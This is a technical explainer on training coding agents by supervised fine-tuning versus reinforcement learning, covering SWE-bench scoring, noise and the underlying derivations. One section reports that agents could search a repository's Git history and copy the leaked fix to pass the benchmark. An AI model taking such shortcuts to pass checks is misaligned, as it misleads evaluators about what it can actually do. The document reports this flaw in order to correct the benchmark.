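# Training Software-Engineering Agents by Supervised Fine-Tuning on Expert Trajectories, Compared with Reinforcement Learning

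## Coding agents, trajectories and benchmark scores

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by repeatedly issuing commands and edits and reading the results. Developers can train one by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. They can also record a stronger agent at work and train a smaller model to reproduce what that agent wrote and did. Much of the interest in whether copying can replace trial and error is practical, because trial and error requires live attempts in isolated environments throughout training, while copying requires recordings made beforehand.

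Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given target tokens (words or fragments of words). Here the target tokens are a stronger agent's reasoning and actions, so the model learns to copy that agent. The stronger agent is called the teacher and the model is called the student. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error on its own attempts, weighting updates by a reward that here usually depends on whether the tests pass.

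Most of the evidence comparing the two methods consists of scores on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. These scores can change by many points for reasons unrelated to training.

### The agent loop

In an invented example, a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. A user opens an issue reporting that "1h 30m", with a space, raises an error. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the repository.

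In its first turn the agent searches the repository for the function's name, which returns a file and a line number. In the second turn it opens the file and finds a text pattern that allows no space between the hours and the minutes. In the third it writes a short script with the user's input, runs it and gets the reported error. In the fourth it edits the pattern to accept spaces between one unit and the next number. In the fifth it reruns its script, gets 5400 seconds, and runs the library's existing tests, which pass. In the sixth it submits a patch, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions.

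The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, defines the tools, formats the inputs and runs the commands. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, provides tools for viewing and editing files, a command line and a way to submit a solution. OpenHands and R2E-Gym do the same job with different tools and formats.

One run of an agent on one task is a rollout, and the full record of it is a trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat a trajectory of K turns as one chronological sequence,

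$$\tau = (x, g_1, r_1, \ldots, g_K, r_K)$$

where x is the opening prompt with the issue, each g is what the model generates (reasoning and a tool call) and each r is what the environment returns. In the invented fix K is 6. Real trajectories run much longer. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, measured an average of 62.5 turns for their teacher on a sample of 100 tasks, and a trajectory often fills 32,000 tokens or more. The model generates each g from everything before it, so the whole record has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can process at once.

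A task that a program can grade has an issue, a repository, a reference patch and two groups of tests. For a real task, the reference patch is the fix that the project's maintainers accepted. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed; in the example, one would check that "1h 30m" gives 5400. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and must still pass after it. Suppose one of these checks that the malformed text "1 0m" raises an error. If an agent fixed the bug by deleting every space from the input, the fail-to-pass test would pass, but the pass-to-pass test would fail because "1 0m" would count as ten minutes.

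### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. Many tasks proved faulty. Some tests rejected correct fixes, others failed because of the operating system or Python version, and some issue texts were too vague to act on. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three of the 12 repositories, Django, SymPy and Sphinx, supply 350 of the 500 tasks, and Django, a web framework, supplies 231 of those.

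The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds on its patched version. The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved. Each task counts for 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead means five more tasks solved.

Agents do not behave identically from run to run, and this gives rise to a second family of scores. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. With N tasks, m runs of each, and c_i successes on task i, the standard estimate is

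$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{m-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}\right]$$

The ratio of binomial coefficients is the chance that k runs picked at random from the m contain no success. For a task that an agent solves in 4 runs out of 10, pass@1 is 0.40 and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67. A stricter metric, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For the same task, pass^2 is 6/45, or 0.13.

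These figures differ widely in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent trained by RL from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, solves 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. With five attempts per task, at least one succeeds on 52.9% of tasks, and all five succeed on only 15.5%.

Pass@k assumes that someone knows which attempt was right, but a user looking at five patches does not. Some papers therefore report the score when a separately trained model, called a verifier, picks one patch from several. Tao and colleagues raise their 32-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.6% to 58.8% by choosing among sixteen attempts. The result is legitimate, but it requires sixteen rollouts per task, and comparing it with another agent's single-attempt score would attribute to training a gain that came from extra computation at test time.

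### The benchmark in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified has little room left to show improvement in the strongest models. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0%, averaged over five trials.

There were already doubts about what such scores mean. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue does not mention. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint requires a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue text doesn't include that name, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue does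 not describe.

The 59.4% of 138 tasks comes to 82, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI judged these extremely difficult or impossible to solve as posed. Yet an average run of Claude Opus 5 fails only about 20 tasks, so it must pass at least 62 of the 82. The reviewers may have overrated the difficulty, or the model may be able to supply details that the issue text leaves out, either by guessing well or because the public fix was in its training data.

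There is direct evidence of such exposure, at least for earlier models. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced some original fixes or issue texts in close detail, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks involve larger changes across several files.

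OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation to switch. The pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check marked 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 249.

Developers of frontier models now also report scores on newer benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 68.8% on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long tasks written from scratch (the benchmark is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview). The same model scores 53.4% on FrontierCode, where the grade depends on code quality as well as hidden tests.

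FrontierCode's grading addresses the problem that a patch can pass the tests and still be unwelcome, which repairing the tests would not fix. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid software maintainers to review patches from five models alongside the original human fixes. The maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. A resolve rate is therefore best read only as the share of tasks on which the model's patch passed the tests.

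Papers on training small models still report SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, August 2026) reports it alongside SWE-bench Pro. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: more methods and models have scores on it than on any competing benchmark, and researchers understand its confounding factors better. Small models also have plenty of room to improve on it. Qwen3-32B scores roughly 23% before further training, and most agents built on models of that size score between 25% and 60%.

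Contamination is also less of a problem here when both training methods start from the same base model. Both versions begin with whatever that model learned about the tasks in its original training, so the effect largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, which it would not do if the base models differed.

### When two scores can be compared

Resolve rates are a fair comparison of two training methods only if the rest of the set-up is the same, including at least the base model, scaffold, context length and turn limit.

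A training method's score can depend on the base model. SWE-smith is a method that plants bugs in working code and records a teacher model repairing them. Shen and colleagues report that agents trained on its data score 32.6% when the base model is Qwen 2.5-32B and 25.3% when it is the newer Qwen 3-32B. They suspect that the method was unintentionally tuned to the older family. A rival method tested only on Qwen 3 could therefore appear better or worse than SWE-smith, depending on which of the two scores it is compared with.

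A coding agent's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of tasks in their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The two models were therefore about equal in R2E-Gym but 32 points apart in nano-agent. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 1.0 to 0 also cut DeepSWE-Preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's score barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.8%, but its temperature was lowered only from 0.2 to 0. When the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose so much that its *SWE-bench Verified* page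 now shows only results from the new version by default.

Shen and colleagues consider context length the largest confounder and group their results by it. An agent with a short context window runs out of room partway through a long task, but it can continue with a longer window and the same weights.

| Model | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | Longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small-2 (24B) | 50.0% | 59.1% | 68.0% (256K) |
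| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 37.3% | 39.7% | 59.2% (128K) |
| FrogBoss-32B | 35.0% | 54.6% | – |
| SERA-32B | 49.5% | 54.2% | – |

SERA-32B, which Shen and colleagues trained by SFT, leads FrogBoss-32B by 14.5 points at a context length of 32K, and the two are level at 64K. Comparing FrogBoss's score at 64K with SERA's at 32K would make FrogBoss look five points better. The scores for the longest windows have no standard deviations from repeated runs and may come from other set-ups, so differences in the table may not reflect context length alone. Scores are also harder to compare because some scaffolds drop old tool outputs from the window, which lets an agent work for longer at the same nominal length.

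*Turn limit.* In experiments with the SWE-Lego agents, the resolve rate rose steeply as the turn limit increased, then levelled off at about 100 to 140 turns. A lower limit can understate an agent's ability. After one pass over the training data, the 8-billion-parameter SWE-Lego agent had reproduced the bug and found the right lines before reaching the 100-turn limit in 35% of its failed runs. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model they compare 100 turns and a 131,072-token context window.

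### Run-to-run noise

Two evaluations of the same model in the same set-up give different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running twelve configurations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, which in principle makes the output deterministic, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still vary. In one such pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a Django task and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

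Shen and colleagues measured the noise in their own training experiments. Across 78 conditions with three random seeds each (234 evaluation runs), standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Many published improvements are about this size. The choice of seed can also reverse a conclusion. In a test of how much of an over-long trajectory to keep for training, keeping 95% of the steps came out ahead with two seeds but 2.2 points behind keeping 92% with the third.

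These magnitudes are about what simple probability predicts. If each of 500 tasks were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be 0.5/√500, or 2.2 points. It is usually lower because an agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Scores are noisier on smaller sets, and Shen and colleagues report deviations of up to 7 points on the 44 Sphinx tasks alone.

How many runs does a comparison need, then? *SERA* offers a formula and a table, and they disagree. The formula is n ≈ (2σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and δ the difference to detect. With σ = 1.2 and δ = 1 it gives 6 runs, but the table says about 15. The formula also answers a different question, since it describes the uncertainty of one average measured against a fixed number. In a comparison of two methods both averages are uncertain. With n runs of each, the standard error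 of the difference is σ√(2/n), and asking that δ be at least twice this gives

$$n \geq \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For σ = 1.2 and a difference of one point, the formula gives 12 runs per method. Even this is lenient, because if the true difference is exactly two standard errors, about half of all experiments will measure a smaller difference and miss it. The usual requirement is an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, which replaces the 8 in the formula with about 15.7. With this change, the formula reproduces the run counts that Bjarnason and colleagues publish for their median deviation of 1.5 points: 36 runs per agent for a difference of one point and 9 for two.

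| True difference | *SERA*, formula | *SERA*, table | Two standard errors of the difference | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 | about 15 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 points | 2 | about 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 points | 1 | about 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 points | 1 | about 2 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are runs per method at σ = 1.2, and those not given in the source are rounded up. They treat σ as known, but an estimate of σ from three runs is rough, so the small entries are too low. The figures also may not include variation from repeating the training, since *SERA* counts evaluation runs.

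By the same calculation, if σ = 1.2 and two papers report one run each, the gap between them should exceed about 3.4 points before it counts as evidence of a real difference. If σ = 1.5, the gap should exceed 4.2 points. With three runs each and σ = 1.2, the threshold falls to about 2 points. Training on SERA's data gave 30.0% over three seeds, against 25.3% for SWE-smith's data with the same teacher, base model and number of trajectories, and this 4.7-point gap is well above the threshold.

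### The fix in the repository's history

Another evaluation flaw inflates scores without adding noise. Each task presents a repository as it stood before the fix, but Git, the version-control system, stores a project's full history of changes. The SWE-bench Verified container images released before 3 September 2025 could still contain later changes, including the fix. In the invented example, an agent could have searched the history for "duration" and copied the maintainers' solution without reading the faulty function.

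Tao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with the leak and 52.6% without it, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% and 42.2%. Noise between single runs could explain the 2.2-point gap but not the 5.0-point gap, so it is unclear from these figures whether larger models gain more from the leak. Teacher models can use the same shortcut while producing training data, so the SWE-Lego pipeline removes future changes from the repositories before recording trajectories.

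A fixed correction won't work for the older scores, because the inflation depends on how often a given agent looks at the history. Tao and colleagues list SWE-Lego's leak-free 52.6% near the scores of two other trained agents of the same size, 52.2% for SWE-Mirror-LM-32B and 53.9% for CWM-32B, but give no leak-free figure for either. CWM-32B also ran in a different scaffold. The ranking of the three is therefore unknown.

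## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each optimise

SFT and RL both take text that a model has already written, compute the probability that the model in training assigns to it, and change the weights to raise or lower that probability. They differ in which model wrote the text and in how much each piece counts.

### The loss over a teacher's trajectory

In a teacher's trajectory (x, g_1, r_1, …, g_K, r_K), let h_k stand for everything that comes before the output g_k, and let g_{k,j} be the j-th token of that output. For one trajectory, the SFT loss is

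$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\left(g_{k,j} \mid h_k,\, g_{k,<j}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model, which RL researchers call the policy, and θ is its weights. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the teacher's next token. Training lowers the average of this loss over all trajectories in the data set.

A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the student gives it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gives it probability 0.01. The gradient on the token's raw score is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is about ten times as large for the unlikely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the student as moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself. In the invented `parse_duration` fix, the student needs little training to finish the function's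 name once the teacher has typed half of it. It may learn much more from the teacher's choice to reproduce the error before editing anything.

The sums run only over the teacher's outputs. The issue text and the environment's replies stay in h_k as input to the student but are never targets. In practice, the training code feeds in the whole record at once and multiplies each token's loss by a mask, which is 1 for the teacher's tokens and 0 for the rest. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that trains an open-weight coding model first by SFT and then by RL, masking the environment's replies in both stages.

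One reason for the mask is practical. The agent never has to write a file listing or a test log, because the scaffold supplies the real output. Without the mask, much of the training would go into predicting such text, and the student could pick up a habit of inventing results. The other reason comes from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x)\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(g_k \mid h_k)\; \text{Env}(r_k \mid h_k, g_k)$$

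The environment's factors do not contain θ, so taking the logarithm and differentiating removes them and leaves exactly the gradient of the masked loss. Masking therefore discards nothing relevant to how the agent should act.

The SFT loss does not include test results, so a developer who wants the student to copy only successful work has to remove failed trajectories before training. In the rest of this section, "filtered SFT" means SFT with those trajectories removed.

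### Expected reward and its gradient

RL starts from the outcome. Let R(τ) be 1 if the patch passes all the required tests and 0 otherwise. The objective is the average reward of the model's own rollouts,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

With a pass/fail reward, J is simply the probability that the model solves a task in one attempt. No one can differentiate through a test suite, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p makes that unnecessary:

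$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares it with the SFT gradient, which averages the same term, ∇log p_θ(τ), over expert demonstrations without multiplying it by R. The policy gradient averages over the current model's rollouts, so RL needs new rollouts throughout training.

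Estimates of the policy gradient from a few rollouts are noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored. RL researchers call the difference between reward and baseline the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network to estimate it. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not need that network because it samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

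### The objective in SWE-Master

Song and colleagues use a modified version. For a group of G rollouts of one task, training maximises the average over tasks of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_{t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\left(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\right)\hat{A}_i\right)$$

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

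The inner sum covers the tokens the model generated in rollout i. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Each batch holds 32 tasks with four rollouts each.

The advantage is leave-one-out, meaning each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. Because the baseline excludes the rollout's own reward, the gradient estimate remains unbiased. The advantage equals G/(G−1) times the difference between the rollout's reward and the mean reward of the whole group, where G is the number of rollouts in the group.

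Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a token from a successful rollout becomes more than 1 + ε_high times as probable as before, its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token from a failed rollout once it becomes less than 1 − ε_low times as probable. If both margins were 0.2, a token at probability 0.8 could rise to 0.96, but one at 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, so the model would be slow to learn rare actions that worked. Song and colleagues therefore set the upper margin wider than the lower one.

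SWE-Master also departs from standard GRPO in three smaller ways. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's sum by the rollout's own length, which reinforces each token more in short successes and penalises each token less in long failures. SWE-Master instead divides by a fixed constant, L_max. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it drops the usual penalty for moving away from the model that SFT produced, so that RL can change the model more freely.

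SWE-Master's reward is pass/fail, except when a rollout runs out of turns or tokens before submitting a patch. SWE-Master then submits the current state of the repository and gives a reward of 0.5 if it passes. Early in RL training, about 20% of rollouts ended without a submission, although about 24% of those had already fixed the issue. If a container fails to start, the pipeline excludes the rollout from the update because the model didn't cause the failure.

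### One task with eight rollouts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `parse_duration` issue and two pass. Filtered SFT gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. The leave-one-out rule compares each success with the seven other attempts, one of which passed, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +6/7. For each failure, two of the seven other attempts passed, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −2/7, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

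| Rollouts that pass | Filtered SFT: success, failure | Leave-one-out: success, failure | With division by the standard deviation: success, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | –, 0 | –, 0 | –, 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1, 0 | +1, −1/7 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1, 0 | +6/7, −2/7 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1, 0 | +4/7, −4/7 | +1, −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 1, 0 | +1/7, −1 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1, – | 0, – | 0, – |

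The last column shows the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, the weights of a task solved once in eight attempts have a combined size of 2, compared with 4.6 for a task solved four times. With it, the totals are 5.3 and 8, so tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves gain relative influence.

RL gives a success more weight when successes are rare, and a failure more weight when failures are rare. Filtered SFT weights all successes equally. It can't directly lower the probability of a particular mistake, although raising the probability of the two successes takes some probability away from the failures. Neither method distinguishes the good steps of a rollout from the bad ones. In RL, a sensible search at the start of a failed attempt gets the same −2/7 weight as the rest of that attempt. Under both methods, a pointless detour in a successful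 attempt gets the full positive weight.

When all eight attempts at a task fail, neither method learns from it, because filtered SFT has no trajectory to keep and every advantage in RL is zero. When all eight pass, filtered SFT trains on all of them, but the RL advantages are again all zero. Golubev and colleagues drop these zero-advantage rollouts before the update.

When a student fails all eight of its own attempts at a task, RL has no learning signal, but a teacher that passes even once supplies a usable demonstration for SFT. Eight teacher successes may also still teach a student that cannot yet solve the task. Song and colleagues nevertheless run their teachers between 3 and 12 times on each issue and keep only issues with both successes and failures in their SFT data.

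Leaving out failures also makes training more stable. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, an objective without negative examples has an upper limit, which the model reaches when it matches the filtered data. A negative weight removes this limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without bound, and training on old failures can severely degrade a model. However, filtered SFT keeps the model close to the source of its data, so progress stalls until someone collects new rollouts.

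### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two objectives with a short derivation, whose ingredients go back to RL research of the 1990s and 2000s. Let μ be the distribution of trajectories from the data source, whether a teacher or an earlier copy of the student. Importance sampling rewrites the student's expected reward as an average over the source's trajectories:

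$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

The environment's factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This step assumes that the source could have produced any trajectory the student can produce. If it could not, the right-hand side leaves out some of the student's successes, which only makes it smaller.

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio is safe because the reward is never negative:

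$$J(\theta) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[R(\tau)\left(1 + \log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right)\right]$$

With a pass/fail reward, only the successful trajectories survive. Write s for the source's success rate and D⁺ for its successful trajectories. Then

$$J(\theta) \geq s\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \in D^+}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau)\right] + C$$

where C does not depend on θ. The first term is the negative of the filtered SFT loss, up to the factor s and a constant. Lowering the loss therefore raises a floor under the student's success rate. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the same proof line by line. Both papers drop C from the final statement. This is harmless for training, but C is what makes the two sides meet. Without it the right-hand side is never positive, and the inequality only confirms that a success rate cannot be negative.

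Suppose a source succeeds on 25% of attempts, as in the eight-rollout example, and the student multiplies the probability of each of the source's successful trajectories by the same factor and succeeds in no other way.

| Student's probability of each success, relative to the source | Student's success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 2.5% | −33% |
| 0.5 times | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| equal | 25% | 25% |
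| 2 times | 50% | 42% |
| 4 times | 100% | 60% |

The bound is exact when the student matches the source, and it loosens as the student moves away in either direction. The gradients also agree where the two match. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a model that trains on its own valid outputs, showing that the SFT update equals the update of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, divided by the share of outputs that were valid. In the example, a REINFORCE step with no baseline points in the same direction as the filtered SFT step and is 2/8 of its size. The match is exact only while the model in training is the same as the model that generated the data.

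### What the bound does not promise

The bound does not guarantee that filtered SFT finds the best policy. Suppose an agent can start a task either by writing a script that reproduces the bug, which leads to success 90% of the time, or by editing straight away, which leads to success 30% of the time. In both cases, success depends on details that the agent cannot foresee. If the source uses each approach on half its attempts, it succeeds on 60% of them, and three quarters of its successes began with a script. A student that copies those successes perfectly will write a script 75% of the time and succeed on 75% of tasks, whereas an agent that always wrote one would succeed on 90%.

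RL would favour that better agent. Filtered SFT rules it out, because an agent that never edits straight away assigns zero probability to a quarter of the training data, so its loss is infinite. More data from the same source would not change this, but sampling again from the improved student would. A second round of filtering and copying raises the success rate from 75% to 84%, and further rounds approach 90%.

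The bound may also be uninformative for long trajectories. Suppose the teacher generates 5,000 tokens in a trajectory and the student's log-probability is lower than the teacher's by an average of only 0.01 per token. The differences add up to 50, and with s = 0.25 the bound on the student's success rate is about −1,200%. If the student starts from a different model than its teacher, the bound will usually be uninformative at the start of training. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect that copying successes helps, but it doesn't show by how much.

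An exact identity describes this distant case better. *GFT* (2026) derives the SFT gradient as a policy gradient over the student's own rollouts, in which only an exact copy of the demonstration is rewarded. Zhu and colleagues give the implied reward as 1/π_θ(y*|x), where y* is the demonstrated output. RL that had to sample this output would almost never receive the reward, because a student that gives each of 5,000 tokens a probability of 0.9 reproduces the whole trajectory about once in 10^229 attempts. SFT avoids this problem by computing the gradient directly from the recorded demonstration, but a different patch that passed every test would still receive no reward.

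The inverse probability in this reward also gives very large weights to demonstrations to which the student assigns low probability. Dynamic fine-tuning cancels it by multiplying the loss by the probability itself, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this yields a tighter bound than ordinary SFT. They compare the methods on school and competition mathematics and on medical questions. With 10,000 training examples, dynamic fine-tuning raised the average mathematics score from 12.6% to 27.8%, while SFT raised it to 16.7%. On the medical questions, dynamic fine-tuning lowered the score from 31.4% to 29.2% while SFT raised it to 33.4%, so a tighter bound does not guarantee a better model. With 100,000 examples, dynamic fine-tuning was ahead on the medical questions too. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the base model brought its scores at 10,000 examples to 28.8% in mathematics and 42.0%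 on the medical questions.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound differently. They weight each trajectory by how much more probable it is under a recent copy of the student than under the source. Small differences compound over thousands of tokens and can make these weights extreme, so the method has to clip or smooth them. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and beat standard SFT on the same data. Neither paper tests its method on agents that work in a repository.

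### Four methods and their training signals

Papers on coding agents use similar names for methods that differ in important ways. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) write the main ones in a common form in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Each method raises the average of w(s, a) log π_θ(a | s), where s is the record so far, a is the next output and w is a weight. A method is defined by who produces s and a and what sets w.

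| Method | Who generates the trajectories | What weights them |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a teacher | The teacher, before training | 1 for every token of a kept trajectory |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model itself, before training | 1 if the patch passes, 0 if it fails |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | For each token, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's |
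| Reinforcement learning | The student, during training | One advantage per rollout, from the test results |

Distillation from a teacher is the method described at the start of this section, with or without tests to filter the trajectories. It requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose text output is all that is available.

Rejection fine-tuning uses the same loss but has no teacher. Golubev and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of 7,249 tasks, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose patches passed (about 9% of attempts), and trained the same model on them for one epoch. They also masked turns with formatting errors. The name can be confusing because many authors use "rejection sampling" for any method that discards failures. Li and colleagues use the term for their SFT baseline, in which a separate teacher produced the 684 trajectories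 they kept. This is distillation, and the student can learn things from it that its own rollouts would never have contained.

In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task and the teacher scores every token the student wrote. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the weight is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the weight is +0.18. The average weight over the student's tokens is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's choices differ from the teacher's and is zero when the two models agree. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the teacher's log-probabilities as a dense reward, unlike ordinary distillation, which trains on fixed teacher sequences.

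The grading needs only one pass of the teacher over the generated text, works on incomplete rollouts, and doesn't use test results. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, which, as Li and colleagues point out, rules out models that return only text. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. By the same logic, a coding agent that misdiagnosed a bug would be penalised most for the diagnosis and little for the faulty patch that resulted.

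RL has the least detailed signal of the four methods, but the one closest to what the benchmark measures. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and about 0.8 bits on average when a quarter of attempts pass, even if the rollout contains thousands of tokens. However, RL can reward a fix that no teacher would have written.

Developers can combine these signals. Miles, a training framework that LMSYS (2026) describes, can train on the teacher's token-level grades alone or add them to GRPO-style advantages from the task reward. Li and colleagues test another combination on coding agents, training the student to match the teacher's outputs in situations the student reached through its own actions. They aim to reduce covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the teacher's recorded trajectories and those the student reaches when it acts.

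## Why imitation can work on long tasks

Many coding agents learn well from recorded expert trajectories, even though they take dozens of turns per task. When an agent acts on its own, one mistake can put it in a situation that no expert trajectory covers. Researchers have long expected this problem, called covariate shift, to hurt imitation most on long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

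### The compounding-error argument

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the objection as a bound, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of steps in the task, also called the horizon. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost C satisfies

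$$C(\text{student}) \leq C(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The argument that imitation errors grow with the square of task length assumes three things: the student sometimes errs even in familiar states, an error leads to states that the teacher never visited, and the student does not recover from there, so every remaining step may also go wrong.

Suppose the error rate is 1% and the task takes 60 turns, which is close to the average for SWE-Lego's teacher. The chance that the student never deviates is 0.99^60, or 55%. If every step after the first deviation is wrong, the student makes 15.2 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.6 if errors don't affect later steps. At 120 turns the averages are 50.6 and 1.2, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps when errors compound. With T turns and an error rate of ε, a first error at step t makes T − t + 1 steps wrong,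 and adding this up over all t gives roughly εT²/2 when errors are rare. Ross and colleagues cite problems where the total error does grow with the square of the task length.

They also prove a better bound, uTε, for a student whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon T. The student must also have a low error rate in the states its own mistakes lead to, so an environment where mistakes are easy to repair does not help a student that has never learned to repair them.

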